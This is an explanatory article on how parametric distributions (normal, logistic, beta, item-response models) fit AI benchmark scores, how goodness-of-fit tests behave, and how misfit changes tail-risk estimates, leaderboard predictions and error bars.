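# How well parametric score distributions fit AI benchmark results, and how misfit affects risk estimates

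## Score distributions, fit tests and tails

An AI evaluation runs a model on a set of inputs, often thousands, and scores each output. Evaluators rarely publish all the scores. They fit a parametric model to them, meaning a distribution or curve whose shape depends on a few numbers, and then work with those numbers. For instance, the mean and standard deviation completely determine a normal curve. Evaluators can also use the fitted curve to estimate how often a response would be more harmful than any seen in the test.

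Such a figure depends as much on the formula as on the data, and the formula may be wrong. A model is misspecified when the true distribution lies outside the chosen family, so that no setting of the parameters reproduces it. This is often harmless when estimating an average, since the average of several thousand scores hardly depends on the curve fitted to them. Misspecification causes more trouble in the tail, the rare extreme part of the distribution, which in safety work usually holds the most harmful outcomes. A curve can fit all the available data closely and still misstate the frequency of a rare event by a factor of several hundred.

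### What the scores vary over

A score distribution describes how scores vary across test items, repeated runs of the same test, prompts, or models, depending on which of these the evaluator varies. Each gives a different distribution, even on the same benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule), and a parametric family that fits one can fit another very poorly.

In coding tests, an agent's overall scores form a narrow hump across runs, while success rates on individual problems cluster at 0 and 1 with little in between. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested software agents, each a language model plus the program through which it uses tools, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues on which automated tests decide success. They ran each of twelve configurations ten times, and the standard deviation of a configuration's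 overall scores was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent coding problems. On average, 79.7% of the problems had five passes or five failures.

Scores also vary with the prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which changes that don't affect a prompt's meaning, such as different spacing or a different order of examples, shifted scores substantially. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) uses the scores of 5,452 language models on MMLU, a knowledge test divided into 57 subjects. For every subject, a standard normality test rejected a normal distribution of scores across models.

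### The usual families

The normal distribution has the density f(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. It arises when many small, independent contributions add up, as they do in the score of one benchmark run, which averages 500 passes and failures. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore assumed normal noise between runs when they calculated how many runs an evaluator needs. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs per agent.

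If the contributions multiply instead, the logarithm of the outcome is normal and the outcome itself is log-normal, with density f(x) = exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (xσ√(2π)) for x above zero and a long right tail. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale and relates that scale to their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. On the paper's fitted conversion, a 0.55 increase in capability multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. If capability were normally distributed in some group of models, their time horizons would therefore be log-normal, and a few very long ones would pull the mean well above the median.

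The logistic distribution has cumulative form F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − μ)/s)), which gives the share of cases at or below x. Its standard deviation is sπ/√3, about 1.81 times the scale s. It looks much like a normal curve, but far from the centre its tail shrinks like exp(−x/s), much more slowly than the normal tail, which shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2σ²). Ho and colleagues modelled an AI model's score on a benchmark as L(α(C − D)), where L(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. One way to read this is that the difficulties of the benchmark's tasks follow a logistic distribution centred on D with scale 1/α, and that a model solves every task whose difficulty is below C, so its score is the share of those tasks.

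The beta distribution is the usual family for success rates, which lie between 0 and 1. Its density is x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1) / B(α, β), where the constant B(α, β) makes the total probability 1, and its mean is α/(α + β). The density has a hump when both parameters are above 1 and is U-shaped when both are below 1. Zhou and colleagues fitted it to per-item success rates (the probability that one attempt at a given problem succeeds) and got parameter values below 1 for all 16 models. The fit for GPT-4.1 was α = 0.17 and β = 0.11, which gives a deep U with a mean near 60%.

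Evaluators observe a count, such as four passes in five attempts, rather than the success rate itself. The beta-binomial distribution models these counts by drawing each problem's success rate p from a beta distribution, then making n attempts that each succeed with probability p. The chance of k successes is C(n, k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The counts vary more than they would if every problem had the same p, which statisticians call overdispersion. GPT-4.1, for example, passed 59.6% of its attempts. If every problem had that success rate, the chance of passing a problem five times out of five would be 0.596⁵, or 7.5%. The fitted beta-binomial gives 50%, and the observed share was 47.5%.

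Judgments by language models show a similar pattern. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) counts how many models in a panel judge an item correctly. A binomial distribution, which assumes a single rate of correct judgments, has one peak, but the real counts peaked at both ends. The misfit also affected the forecast for majority votes. Under the binomial, their error rate keeps falling as the panel grows, but the actual error rate stayed flat.

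### The item-response model

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, models individual answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, respondent i answers item j correctly with probability L(θᵢ − bⱼ), where L is the logistic function, θ is ability and b is difficulty. This probability is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 95% when it is three units above. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses this formula for language models that grade pupils' answers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses it for planning tasks and treats each combination of model and test condition as one respondent.

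Two refinements are common. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives each item a discrimination a, making the probability of success L(a(θ − b)). When a is large, a small gain in ability raises the odds of success sharply. When ability equals difficulty, the success rate is one half for any value of a. Multiple-choice tests also need a floor, because a respondent who knows nothing still guesses right some of the time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the formula with a guessing parameter c as c + (1 − c) · L(a(θ − b)), where c is about 0.25 for questions with four options.

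All these versions assume that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false for AI systems but keep it for simplicity, while the planning paper argues from its data that there are two distinct planning abilities. Benchmarks also have many questions and few models, the reverse of a school exam with its many pupils and few questions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the precision of the item parameters depends mainly on the number of respondents, here the models, and cites simulations in which this imbalance, together with non-normal abilities, made the estimates less reliable.

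### Why scores crowd against 0% and 100%

A normal curve fits benchmark scores poorly near 100%, because scores there can fall much further than they can rise. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a 98% chance of success. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 100), or 1.4 points, and a normal curve with a mean of 98% and that standard deviation puts nearly 8% of its probability above 100%. *Testing for normality in regression models* (Midway and White, 2025) similarly notes that survival rates in ecology, which are bounded at 0 and 1, can look normal when the mean is near 0.5 and the spread is small, but stop looking normal as the mean moves away from 0.5 or the spread grows.

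The logistic curve produces skew across models too. If three models' abilities exceed a benchmark's difficulty by 2, 3 and 4 units, their scores are 88%, 95% and 98%. The abilities are evenly spaced, but the weakest model scores 7 points below the middle one and the strongest only 3 points above it. Near 0% the skew reverses, and scores there also provide little information about ability. Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most models so far score on the flat bottom of the curve.

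*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports an extreme case of crowding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated a person 210 times on a scale with a midpoint of 4, and its answers hardly varied from a median of 1.00. The researchers had planned to use t tests, which assume normality, but made rank-based tests their primary analysis after the data failed a normality check. They also omitted one standard measure of effect size for Claude because it divides by the spread of the answers, which was close to zero.

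### Checking the fit

Goodness of fit means how closely a fitted model matches the data. The quickest way to check it is a quantile–quantile plot, which plots the sorted scores against the values that the fitted distribution has at the same ranks. If the fit is good, the points form a straight line. If the data have a heavier upper tail than the fitted distribution, the points at the right end rise above the line. Ghasemi and Zahediasl (2012), in *Normality Tests for Statistical Analysis*, call visual checks usually unreliable but see a benefit in letting readers judge for themselves. The plot is less useful for judging tails because the last points are the noisiest, each resting on one observation.

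Formal tests reduce the mismatch to a single number and calculate how often data from the fitted family would give one at least as large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curve of the data, Fₙ(x), and the fitted one, F(x). Both curves start at 0 and end at 1, so the large gaps are in the middle and the test barely detects misfit in the tails. Ghasemi and Zahediasl list high sensitivity to extreme values among the test's limitations, but this seems inconsistent with its definition. If the largest of 1,000 scores moves from 4 standard deviations above the mean to 40 and the fitted curve stays fixed, no gap changes by more than 0.001. Their other criticism, that the test has low power, is better supported.

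The Anderson–Darling test squares the gaps between the empirical distribution Fₙ and the fitted distribution F, weights them and adds them up. Hoffmann and Börner (2018), in *The risk function of the goodness-of-fit tests for tail models*, write the general form as n ∫ (Fₙ − F)² w(F) dF, with weight w(t) = 1 / (tᵃ(1 − t)ᵇ). Setting a = b = 0 weights all parts of the distribution equally and gives the Cramér–von Mises test. Setting a = b = 1 gives Anderson–Darling, in which a gap at the 99.9th percentile counts about 250 times as much as the same gap at the median. Setting a = 0 and b above 0 gives extra weight only to the upper tail. Hoffmann and Börner recommend b = 1 for this, and show that at b = 2 the expected value of the statistic is infinite. They wanted to choose the threshold above which to fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a family designed for tails.

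The Shapiro–Wilk test checks only whether scores follow a normal distribution. Its statistic, W, measures how well the sorted scores correlate with the values expected from a sorted normal sample, and equals 1 for a perfect match. In the rating study above, W was 0.84 for human raters and 0.04 for Claude. *Min-max approach for comparison of univariate normality tests* compares tests on 72 non-normal distributions and ranks Shapiro–Wilk second for samples of 25 and 50, and first for samples of 75.

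A common mistake is to estimate the mean and standard deviation from the data and then look up the test result in a table that assumes they were known in advance. Fitting pulls the curve towards the data, so the gaps between them are smaller than the table assumes. *Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit* (2024) notes that the p-values must then come from simulation. Critical values for the Anderson–Darling test also differ between distribution families. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, lists published tables for several families, including the normal, log-normal and logistic.

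Information criteria rank parametric families against each other but don't test whether the best one fits well. The Akaike criterion is 2k − 2 ln(likelihood), where k is the number of parameters and the likelihood is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. The Bayesian criterion replaces 2k with k ln(n), where n is the number of observations, so it penalizes each parameter more in a large sample. Lower values are better for both. The log-likelihood is a sum over all observations, so the middle of the distribution, where most scores lie, strongly influences the ranking.

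The remaining check is to fit the distribution to one part of the data and predict the rest. Zhou and colleagues did this with their beta-binomial, using 50 random splits of the problems for each AI model. They predicted the share of held-out problems that a model would pass five times out of five, and missed by 7.9 percentage points on average. The average error was 7.7 points when they used the share observed in the first half as the prediction. Averaging over the splits removed most of the noise from having only 50 problems in each half, and left the beta-binomial with a bias of 1.6 points. The formula was therefore about right on average, but on any single split it predicted no better than the observed share. A held-out check also cannot reveal errors on rare, difficult kinds of problem that appear in neither half.

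### What passing or failing a test is worth

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a family that is wrong. *When Normality Tests Detect Equilibrium Distributions of Finite N-Body Systems* (2025), a physics paper, measures power for one fixed departure from normality at many sample sizes. With 10 observations, Shapiro–Wilk rejected normality in 4% of trials, no better than the usual false-alarm rate of 5%. With 100 it rejected in 44% of trials, and with 500 in all of them. Kolmogorov–Smirnov rejected in 5%, 10% and 40% of trials at the same sample sizes.

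Bjarnason and colleagues tested their assumption that the noise in agent scores is normal, and 11 of the 12 groups of runs passed the Shapiro–Wilk test. But each group had only ten runs, and many non-normal distributions would also pass with a sample that small, so the result is evidence only against gross departures from normality.

Large samples have the opposite problem, because fit tests reject a distribution over very small deviations. When the parameters are known, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n. That is 0.43 for 10 observations, 0.043 for 1,000 and 0.0014 for a million, and hardly any real data follow a textbook curve that closely. Ghasemi and Zahediasl note that such small deviations, though statistically significant, do not affect the results of tests on means. Similarly, Midway and White found in simulations that when the normality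 assumption failed, switching from a t test to a rank-based test raised the power to detect a difference between two groups by only 3 to 4%.

Smola's benchmarks show that sample size alone can strongly affect whether a test rejects normality. Besides the 57 MMLU subjects, the test rejected normality on all 56 tasks of a benchmark for text-embedding models, which had scores from up to 263 models. It rejected normality on only 60 of the 114 benchmarks in a pooled set. That set covers 118 models, but most scores are missing, leaving an average of about 37 per benchmark. Smola attributes the lower count to the test's lower statistical power, so the other 54 benchmarks may also have non-normal scores.

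### Quantities read from the tail

A quantile is the score that a stated fraction of cases do not exceed, so 99% of cases are at or below the 99% quantile. The exceedance probability starts from a stated score instead and is the chance that a case exceeds it. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average score within a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the mean harm among the worst 1% of responses. Unlike a quantile, CVaR takes into account how bad those worst cases are.

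Calibration and coverage describe whether such figures can be trusted. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an evaluator gives each of 10,000 responses a 0.1% chance of being harmful, about ten should be harmful. Coverage is how often an interval contains the true value, which for a 95% interval should be 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues simulated data like their own and computed a 95% interval that treats all 495 runs of a model as independent. It contained the success rate over new problems in only 60 to 72% of the simulated data sets, because five runs of the same problem are far from independent evidence.

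A better-fitting distribution family improves interval coverage but does not guarantee it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits binomial and beta-binomial models to repeated judgments by language models and compares the estimates with human labels. The binomial model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and the beta-binomial model in 26. On the harder of the two test sets, the beta-binomial model's 95% intervals contained the actual false-acceptance rate in only 57% of settings.

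### A normal and a logistic tail side by side

If an evaluator with 1,000 harm scores cannot decide between a normal and a logistic distribution, the choice can greatly change the estimated probability of extreme scores, even when both distributions have the same mean and standard deviation. Under the logistic distribution, the probability of a score more than k standard deviations above the mean is 1 / (1 + exp(kπ/√3)). At k = 4, this is 0.071% (1 in 1,416), compared with 0.0032% under the normal distribution, a ratio of 22. At k = 5, the logistic probability is 1 in 8,683 and the normal probability is about 1 in 3.5 million, a ratio of 402.

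| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Logistic | Ratio | Expected in 1,000 scores, normal | Expected in 1,000 scores, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28% | 2.59% | 1.1 | 23 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.431% | 3.2 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.071% | 22 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.000029% | 0.0115% | 402 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |

In a sample of 1,000 scores, the normal and logistic distributions differ by only three expected observations beyond two standard deviations, and chance alone typically moves the count by about five in either direction. Beyond three standard deviations, the expected count is one under the normal distribution and four under the logistic. Beyond four, the sample will very likely contain no scores if the distribution is normal, and it will contain none about half the time if the distribution is logistic. Finding none proves little, because the 95% upper limit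 on the probability of a score that high is still 0.3%. That limit is four times the logistic probability (0.07%) and more than ninety times the normal one.

Fit tests do better than these counts suggest, because they use the whole sample. In *A goodness-of-fit test based on the empirical characteristic function* (2013), six tests rejected normality for logistic data between 27% and 72% of the time with 250 observations, and between 51% and 93% with 500. With 1,000 logistic scores, the Akaike criterion would favour the logistic family over the normal by about 29 points on average, a wide margin. An evaluator choosing only between these two families can usually pick the right one.

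Much of that evidence comes from outside the far tail, however. The widest gap between the two cumulative curves is 0.023, and it lies about 0.7 standard deviations from the mean. That gap is evidence about scores beyond five standard deviations only because the logistic formula links the shape of the tail to the shape of the middle, and real harm scores may not follow that formula. For example, a distribution could be exactly normal up to three standard deviations and thin out at the logistic rate from there. Its probability beyond five would be about 125 times the normal one. Yet a sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, only one or two scores beyond three standard deviations, and a quarter of samples would contain none. A fit test cannot detect a difference that does not show up in the sample, which is why extreme-value theory models the largest observations directly.

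The effect of the choice of distribution family also depends on which risk measure is used. For the worst 1% of cases, CVaR is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean under the normal distribution and 3.1 under the logistic. For the worst 1 in 10,000, it is 4.0 under the normal and 5.6 under the logistic, about 40% higher. The probability of a score more than five standard deviations above the mean differs 400-fold. Over a million responses, the normal distribution implies a 25% chance of even one such score, while the logistic implies about 115 of them. A rule that caps the average severity of the worst cases is therefore less sensitive to the choice of distribution than a rule that caps the probability of crossing a fixed threshold, provided that harm grows in proportion to the score.

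## Scores of many models across many benchmarks

A leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models by test score, is built from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Running every model on every benchmark is expensive, so most of these tables have gaps, and evaluators fit statistical models to estimate the missing scores.

Smola studied how well a model's scores on a few benchmarks predict its scores on the rest. Of the three tables introduced earlier, the one with 5,452 language models and 57 MMLU subjects is complete. The table of 263 text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, covers 56 tasks and is 77% full. The pooled table, with 118 models and 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, is 31% full. Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly because better models tend to score higher on most of them.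 In the MMLU table, two weighted combinations of subjects account for 90% of the variance between models. Reaching 90% takes six combinations in the text-embedding table and eight in the pooled table.

### A normal model that fails its tests

Smola rescales the scores on each benchmark to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, estimates the correlations between benchmarks, and treats each model's set of scores as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution. In this distribution, the scores on each benchmark follow a bell curve, and so does every weighted sum of scores across benchmarks. For a new model tested on a set A of benchmarks, the predicted scores on the remaining set U are their conditional mean, ẑ_U = R_UA R_AA⁻¹ z_A. Here z_A holds the rescaled observed scores, R_AA the correlations among the benchmarks in A, and R_UA the correlations between the two sets. For example, if the model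 was tested on only one benchmark and scored two standard deviations above average, its predicted score on another benchmark with a correlation of 0.9 is 1.8 standard deviations above average.

Real scores don't follow this distribution. Every MMLU subject and embedding task failed the Shapiro–Wilk tests described earlier, but only 60 of the 114 pooled benchmarks did. The median W was 0.84 for MMLU and 0.89 for the embedding tasks, so these departures from normality are large and not just the result of large samples. Joint tests of skewness and tail weight across all columns also rejected normality for MMLU and for the 133 embedding models with complete rows.

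The count of 60 mostly reflects how many scores each column had. At the 5% level, Shapiro–Wilk rejects normality if W is below about 0.94 for 37 scores, the average per column in the pooled table, but only if W is below about 0.84 for ten scores. A benchmark as far from normal as the typical MMLU subject would usually fail with 37 scores but could easily pass with ten, and eight of the pooled columns have only three. The pooled table includes MMLU subjects, which all failed when Smola tested them on 5,452 models.

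### Why the predictions survive

The prediction formula does not need normality. Any linear prediction of the score on benchmark j has the form w·z_A, where w is a list of weights. Its expected squared error is

E(z_j − w·z_A)² = 1 − 2w·r + wᵀR_AA w,

where r lists the correlations between benchmark j and the benchmarks in A. The right-hand side contains only correlations, because the rescaling has already fixed the means and variances, and the shape of the distribution does not appear. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives R_AA w = r, so the best weights are w = R_AA⁻¹ r. These are the weights in the conditional-mean formula, which is therefore the best linear predictor for every distribution with the same means and covariances. If the scores were normal, no curved predictor could beat it either, and that is the only guarantee lost when normality fails.

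The correlations also determine the expected accuracy. The unexplained share of variance is 1 − rᵀR_AA⁻¹r, or 19% in the example with a correlation of 0.9. Smola checked this forecast on held-out models, using five MMLU subjects chosen to explain as much variance as possible. The correlations implied an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.921, and the actual R² was 0.920. With the same five subjects, two matrix-completion methods reached 0.900 and 0.788. A pretrained model for filling gaps in tables also did far worse than the normal model, so there is no sign that a more flexible predictor would have been much more accurate.

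The forecast failed badly on BenchPress, a table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks that was compiled from papers and model documentation and is only a third full. The implied R² was 0.756, but the actual R² was −0.085, which is worse than predicting the average every time. Too few models have scores on the same benchmarks for the correlations to be reliable. The assumption of normality may also contribute, because Smola estimates the correlations for tables with many gaps using an algorithm that assumes normal scores. Computing each correlation directly from the models that have both scores raised R² to 0.301 on BenchPress, but only from 0.593 to 0.614 on the pooled table. The gain on BenchPress could be chance, since a similar gain under another selection rule was not statistically significant.

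The argument also assumes that new models have the same means and covariances as old ones. Smola tested this on benchmark data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, using the scores of earlier models to predict those of models released from January 2025 onwards. New models scored far above old ones. When Smola measured errors against the new models' own average, no way of choosing five benchmarks gave an R² above zero.

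### What the bell curve gets wrong

Means and covariances constrain extreme scores much less. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of cases at least k standard deviations above the mean can be anything from zero to 1/(1 + k²). The upper limit is 20% for two standard deviations and 10% for three, whereas the normal distribution gives 2.3% and 0.135%. Two tables could therefore support equally accurate linear predictions but differ greatly in how often a model gets a very high score.

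Suppose models average 60% on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 20 points. A fitted bell curve puts 2.3% of models above 100% and the 99th percentile at 106.5%. A beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 2 has the same mean and standard deviation, but its 99th percentile is 95.8%. The bell curve puts 4.0% of models above 95%, almost three times the beta distribution's 1.4%.

On a hard benchmark, the error is in the opposite direction and can be much larger. If the mean and standard deviation are both 10%, the bell curve gives a 0.003% chance that a model scores above 50%. The beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (α = 0.8, β = 7.2) gives 0.44%, about 140 times as much. This case is more worrying for an evaluator who wants to know how likely a new model is to be good at something most models cannot do.

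Knowing some of the model's other scores narrows the range of likely scores, but a normal distribution still has the wrong shape. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the predictions have an R² of 0.92, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. For a predicted score of 97%, a normal error distribution then implies a 30% chance of a score above 100%. It also assumes the same spread of errors for every AI model, although errors have less room near the ceiling. The predicted scores themselves rarely fall outside the possible range. In the three tables above, at most about 1% of them did, and moving them back to the limit raised R² by at most 0.005.

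The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), maps scores between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so a normal model fitted to logits never predicts a score above 100%. When Smola tried this, the predictions got worse. With five benchmarks chosen so that each remaining benchmark correlates closely with at least one of them, R² on the pooled table fell from 0.614 to 0.486. It also fell on the embedding tasks and BenchPress, and stayed level on MMLU. One likely reason is that the logit makes a step from 98% to 99% about as large as one from 50% to 67%, which magnifies the noise in near-perfect scores. Smola kept the raw scores, which makes sense when the aim is a small average error. The comparison did not cover the probability of extreme scores, where the logit may still do better.

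### One capability number per model

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number that, according to Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks. In the paper behind the index, Ho and colleagues fitted the logistic curve described earlier, L(α(C − D)), to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the possible model-benchmark scores were missing. They chose the capabilities C, difficulties D and slopes α that minimized the squared errors, with a small penalty on large values. Adding the same constant to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. They therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 free parameters, with about five scores per parameter.

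Here the shape of the curve affects even the average prediction, so Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. In cross-validation, the mean squared error on held-out scores was 0.0098 for the logistic curve and 0.0095 for the line, so both typically missed by about 10 percentage points. Information criteria favoured the logistic curve by 18 points. This evidence hardly separates the two, but they differ a lot near the ceiling. If both have the same midpoint and the same slope there, the line reaches 95% when α(C − D) is 1.8, and the logistic curve reaches it at 2.9. A forecast of when models will pass 95% on a benchmark could therefore depend heavily on which curve is used.

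Shapiro–Wilk, Anderson–Darling and Jarque–Bera, which uses skewness and tail weight, all rejected normality for the residuals, the gaps between data and fit. Kolmogorov–Smirnov did not (p ≈ 0.81), but it has low power and is largely insensitive to the tails, so the three rejections are more informative. Ho and colleagues had assumed normal noise when they simulated whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They do not consider the misfit critical because they care mainly about the trend among frontier models. But frontier models set the records, and records depend on the upper tail of the noise. If that tail is heavier than normal, lucky outliers would set more of the records, and the simulated false-alarm rate, already 38% on average, could be too low.

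The single index score predicts most benchmarks fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the predicted score was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Estimating a Claude model's coding ability from the index alone would therefore probably underestimate it.

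The overall trend is less sensitive to such problems. Ho and colleagues repeated their estimate 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median growth in frontier capability was 0.54 units a year, close to the estimate of 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Epoch AI also converts index values back into expected scores with a logistic curve for each benchmark. These curves show the average score at a given capability, but the chance that a particular model exceeds 90% also depends on how widely scores scatter around the curve.

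Epoch AI now combines item response theory with Bayesian modelling, which estimates a range of plausible values for each parameter. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a forum post, uses this approach to rebuild the index with one ability and with four, including agentic capabilities and fluid intelligence. It also estimates when AI will reach various levels of human performance. Four of its ten runs reached a second solution, which placed the human levels slightly differently and moved the estimated dates by a few months to several years. The data therefore did not determine a single answer, although extra dimensions can describe the models better.

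### Testing whether one ability is enough

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested the one-ability assumption on answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It used confirmatory factor analysis, which explains the correlations between answers by a few unobserved abilities, called factors. The researcher specifies in advance which questions depend on which factors. The paper compared six such specifications for the leaderboard's six benchmarks, using repeated random samples of questions.

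Their first measure, RMSEA, summarizes how far a structure's implied correlations are from the observed ones. The other two use held-out data. AUC is the probability that the fitted structure ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and the mean absolute error is the average gap between prediction and outcome.

| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | Held-out AUC (higher is better) | Held-out mean absolute error |
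|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| General ability acting through six benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| General ability plus six unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| General ability plus six correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

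The structure that best fit the observed correlations, as measured by RMSEA, was among the worst at predicting held-out answers. The structure with a general ability and six unrelated benchmark abilities did well on all three measures. A structure with only the general ability did nearly as well, which helps explain why a single-number index can be useful even though its central assumption is false.

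None of the six structures accounted for all the correlations. Answers to some questions remained related after controlling for the abilities, whereas standard item-response models assume that answers are independent once ability is known. Hardy and colleagues also point out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so several thousand entries carry less information than the same number of unrelated models. Testing on models related to those used for fitting can make predictions look more accurate than they would be for a new developer's models. With five benchmarks chosen to explain the most variance, Smola's R² on the embedding tasks was 0.790 for randomly held-out models, but averaged 0.620 when one developer's models were held out at a time. On MMLU, where Smola held out families of language models, R² fell only from 0.920 to 0.903.

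Hardy and colleagues also measured how reliably performance grows with model size. They defined reliability as β²/(β² + V), where β is the average slope and V is the variance of the slopes across groups such as benchmarks, architectures and contributors. Reliability was 0.53 for raw benchmark scores, which means the standard deviation of the slopes was almost as large as the average slope. It was 0.97 for the general ability. Part of this difference probably comes from how general ability is defined, since it leaves out whatever is specific to one benchmark. The size trend for general ability can therefore be consistent across groups even when the trend on a particular benchmark is much weaker or reversed.

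## Error bars on an average score

A benchmark score is usually an average over test items, and the standard error bar is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula treats the average as a draw from a normal distribution. It works well when a test has many items and the model fails a fair number of them. It can be badly wrong when failures are rare, as evaluators hope they will be in a safety test.

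### Where the 1.96 comes from

Suppose the n items of a test are drawn independently from a large pool, and a model's scores over that pool have mean μ and finite variance σ². The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of the scores has variance nσ² and their average, s̄, has variance σ²/n. The standard deviation of s̄, σ/√n, is called the standard error. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of √n(s̄ − μ) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² as n grows, whatever the distribution of the item scores. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so for large n the interval s̄ ± 1.96σ/√n contains μ in about 95% of tests. Evaluators don't know σ, so they use the standard deviation of the observed scores instead.

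For pass/fail items, σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. If a model passes 700 of 1,000 items, its score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 points, and a 95% interval from 67.2% to 72.8%.

The average score can closely follow a normal distribution even when the item scores do not, as with pass/fail scores, which take only two values. One measure of how closely is the skewness of the average, (1 − 2p)/√(np(1 − p)), which is zero for a normal distribution. It is −0.03 in the example, but −0.97, a strong skew, for 50 items with a 98% success rate. When p is close to 0 or 1, np(1 − p) is roughly the expected number of the rarer outcome (failures, if p is close to 1), so the accuracy of the approximation depends on that number as well as on the number of items.

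In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argued for using this formula on language models. Meta had already published simple intervals for its Llama 3 models, but Miller thought the intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because they treated questions about the same passage as independent. He recommended printing the standard error beneath every score, adjusting it when questions come in related groups (clusters), and comparing two models question by question. He also gave a formula for the number of questions a test needs. Under his example assumptions, a test needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, and he suggested that new tests have at least 1,000.

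### Tests with few items

Many newer tests are far smaller, because expert-written items are expensive. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) cite a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine-learning benchmark with 75 tasks. They argue that with fewer than a few hundred items, the normal interval is unreliable and usually too narrow.

To test this, they simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. With 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. It missed more often with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

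For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval to the normal interval. The normal interval uses the standard error at the observed rate p̂. The Wilson interval uses the standard error at each possible rate p, and contains every p with |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior in which all success rates are equally likely. After S successes in n items, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is its middle 95%.

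A third method, the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities without a normal approximation. It excludes a possible true rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one, or of a result at least as low, would be below 2.5%. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary.

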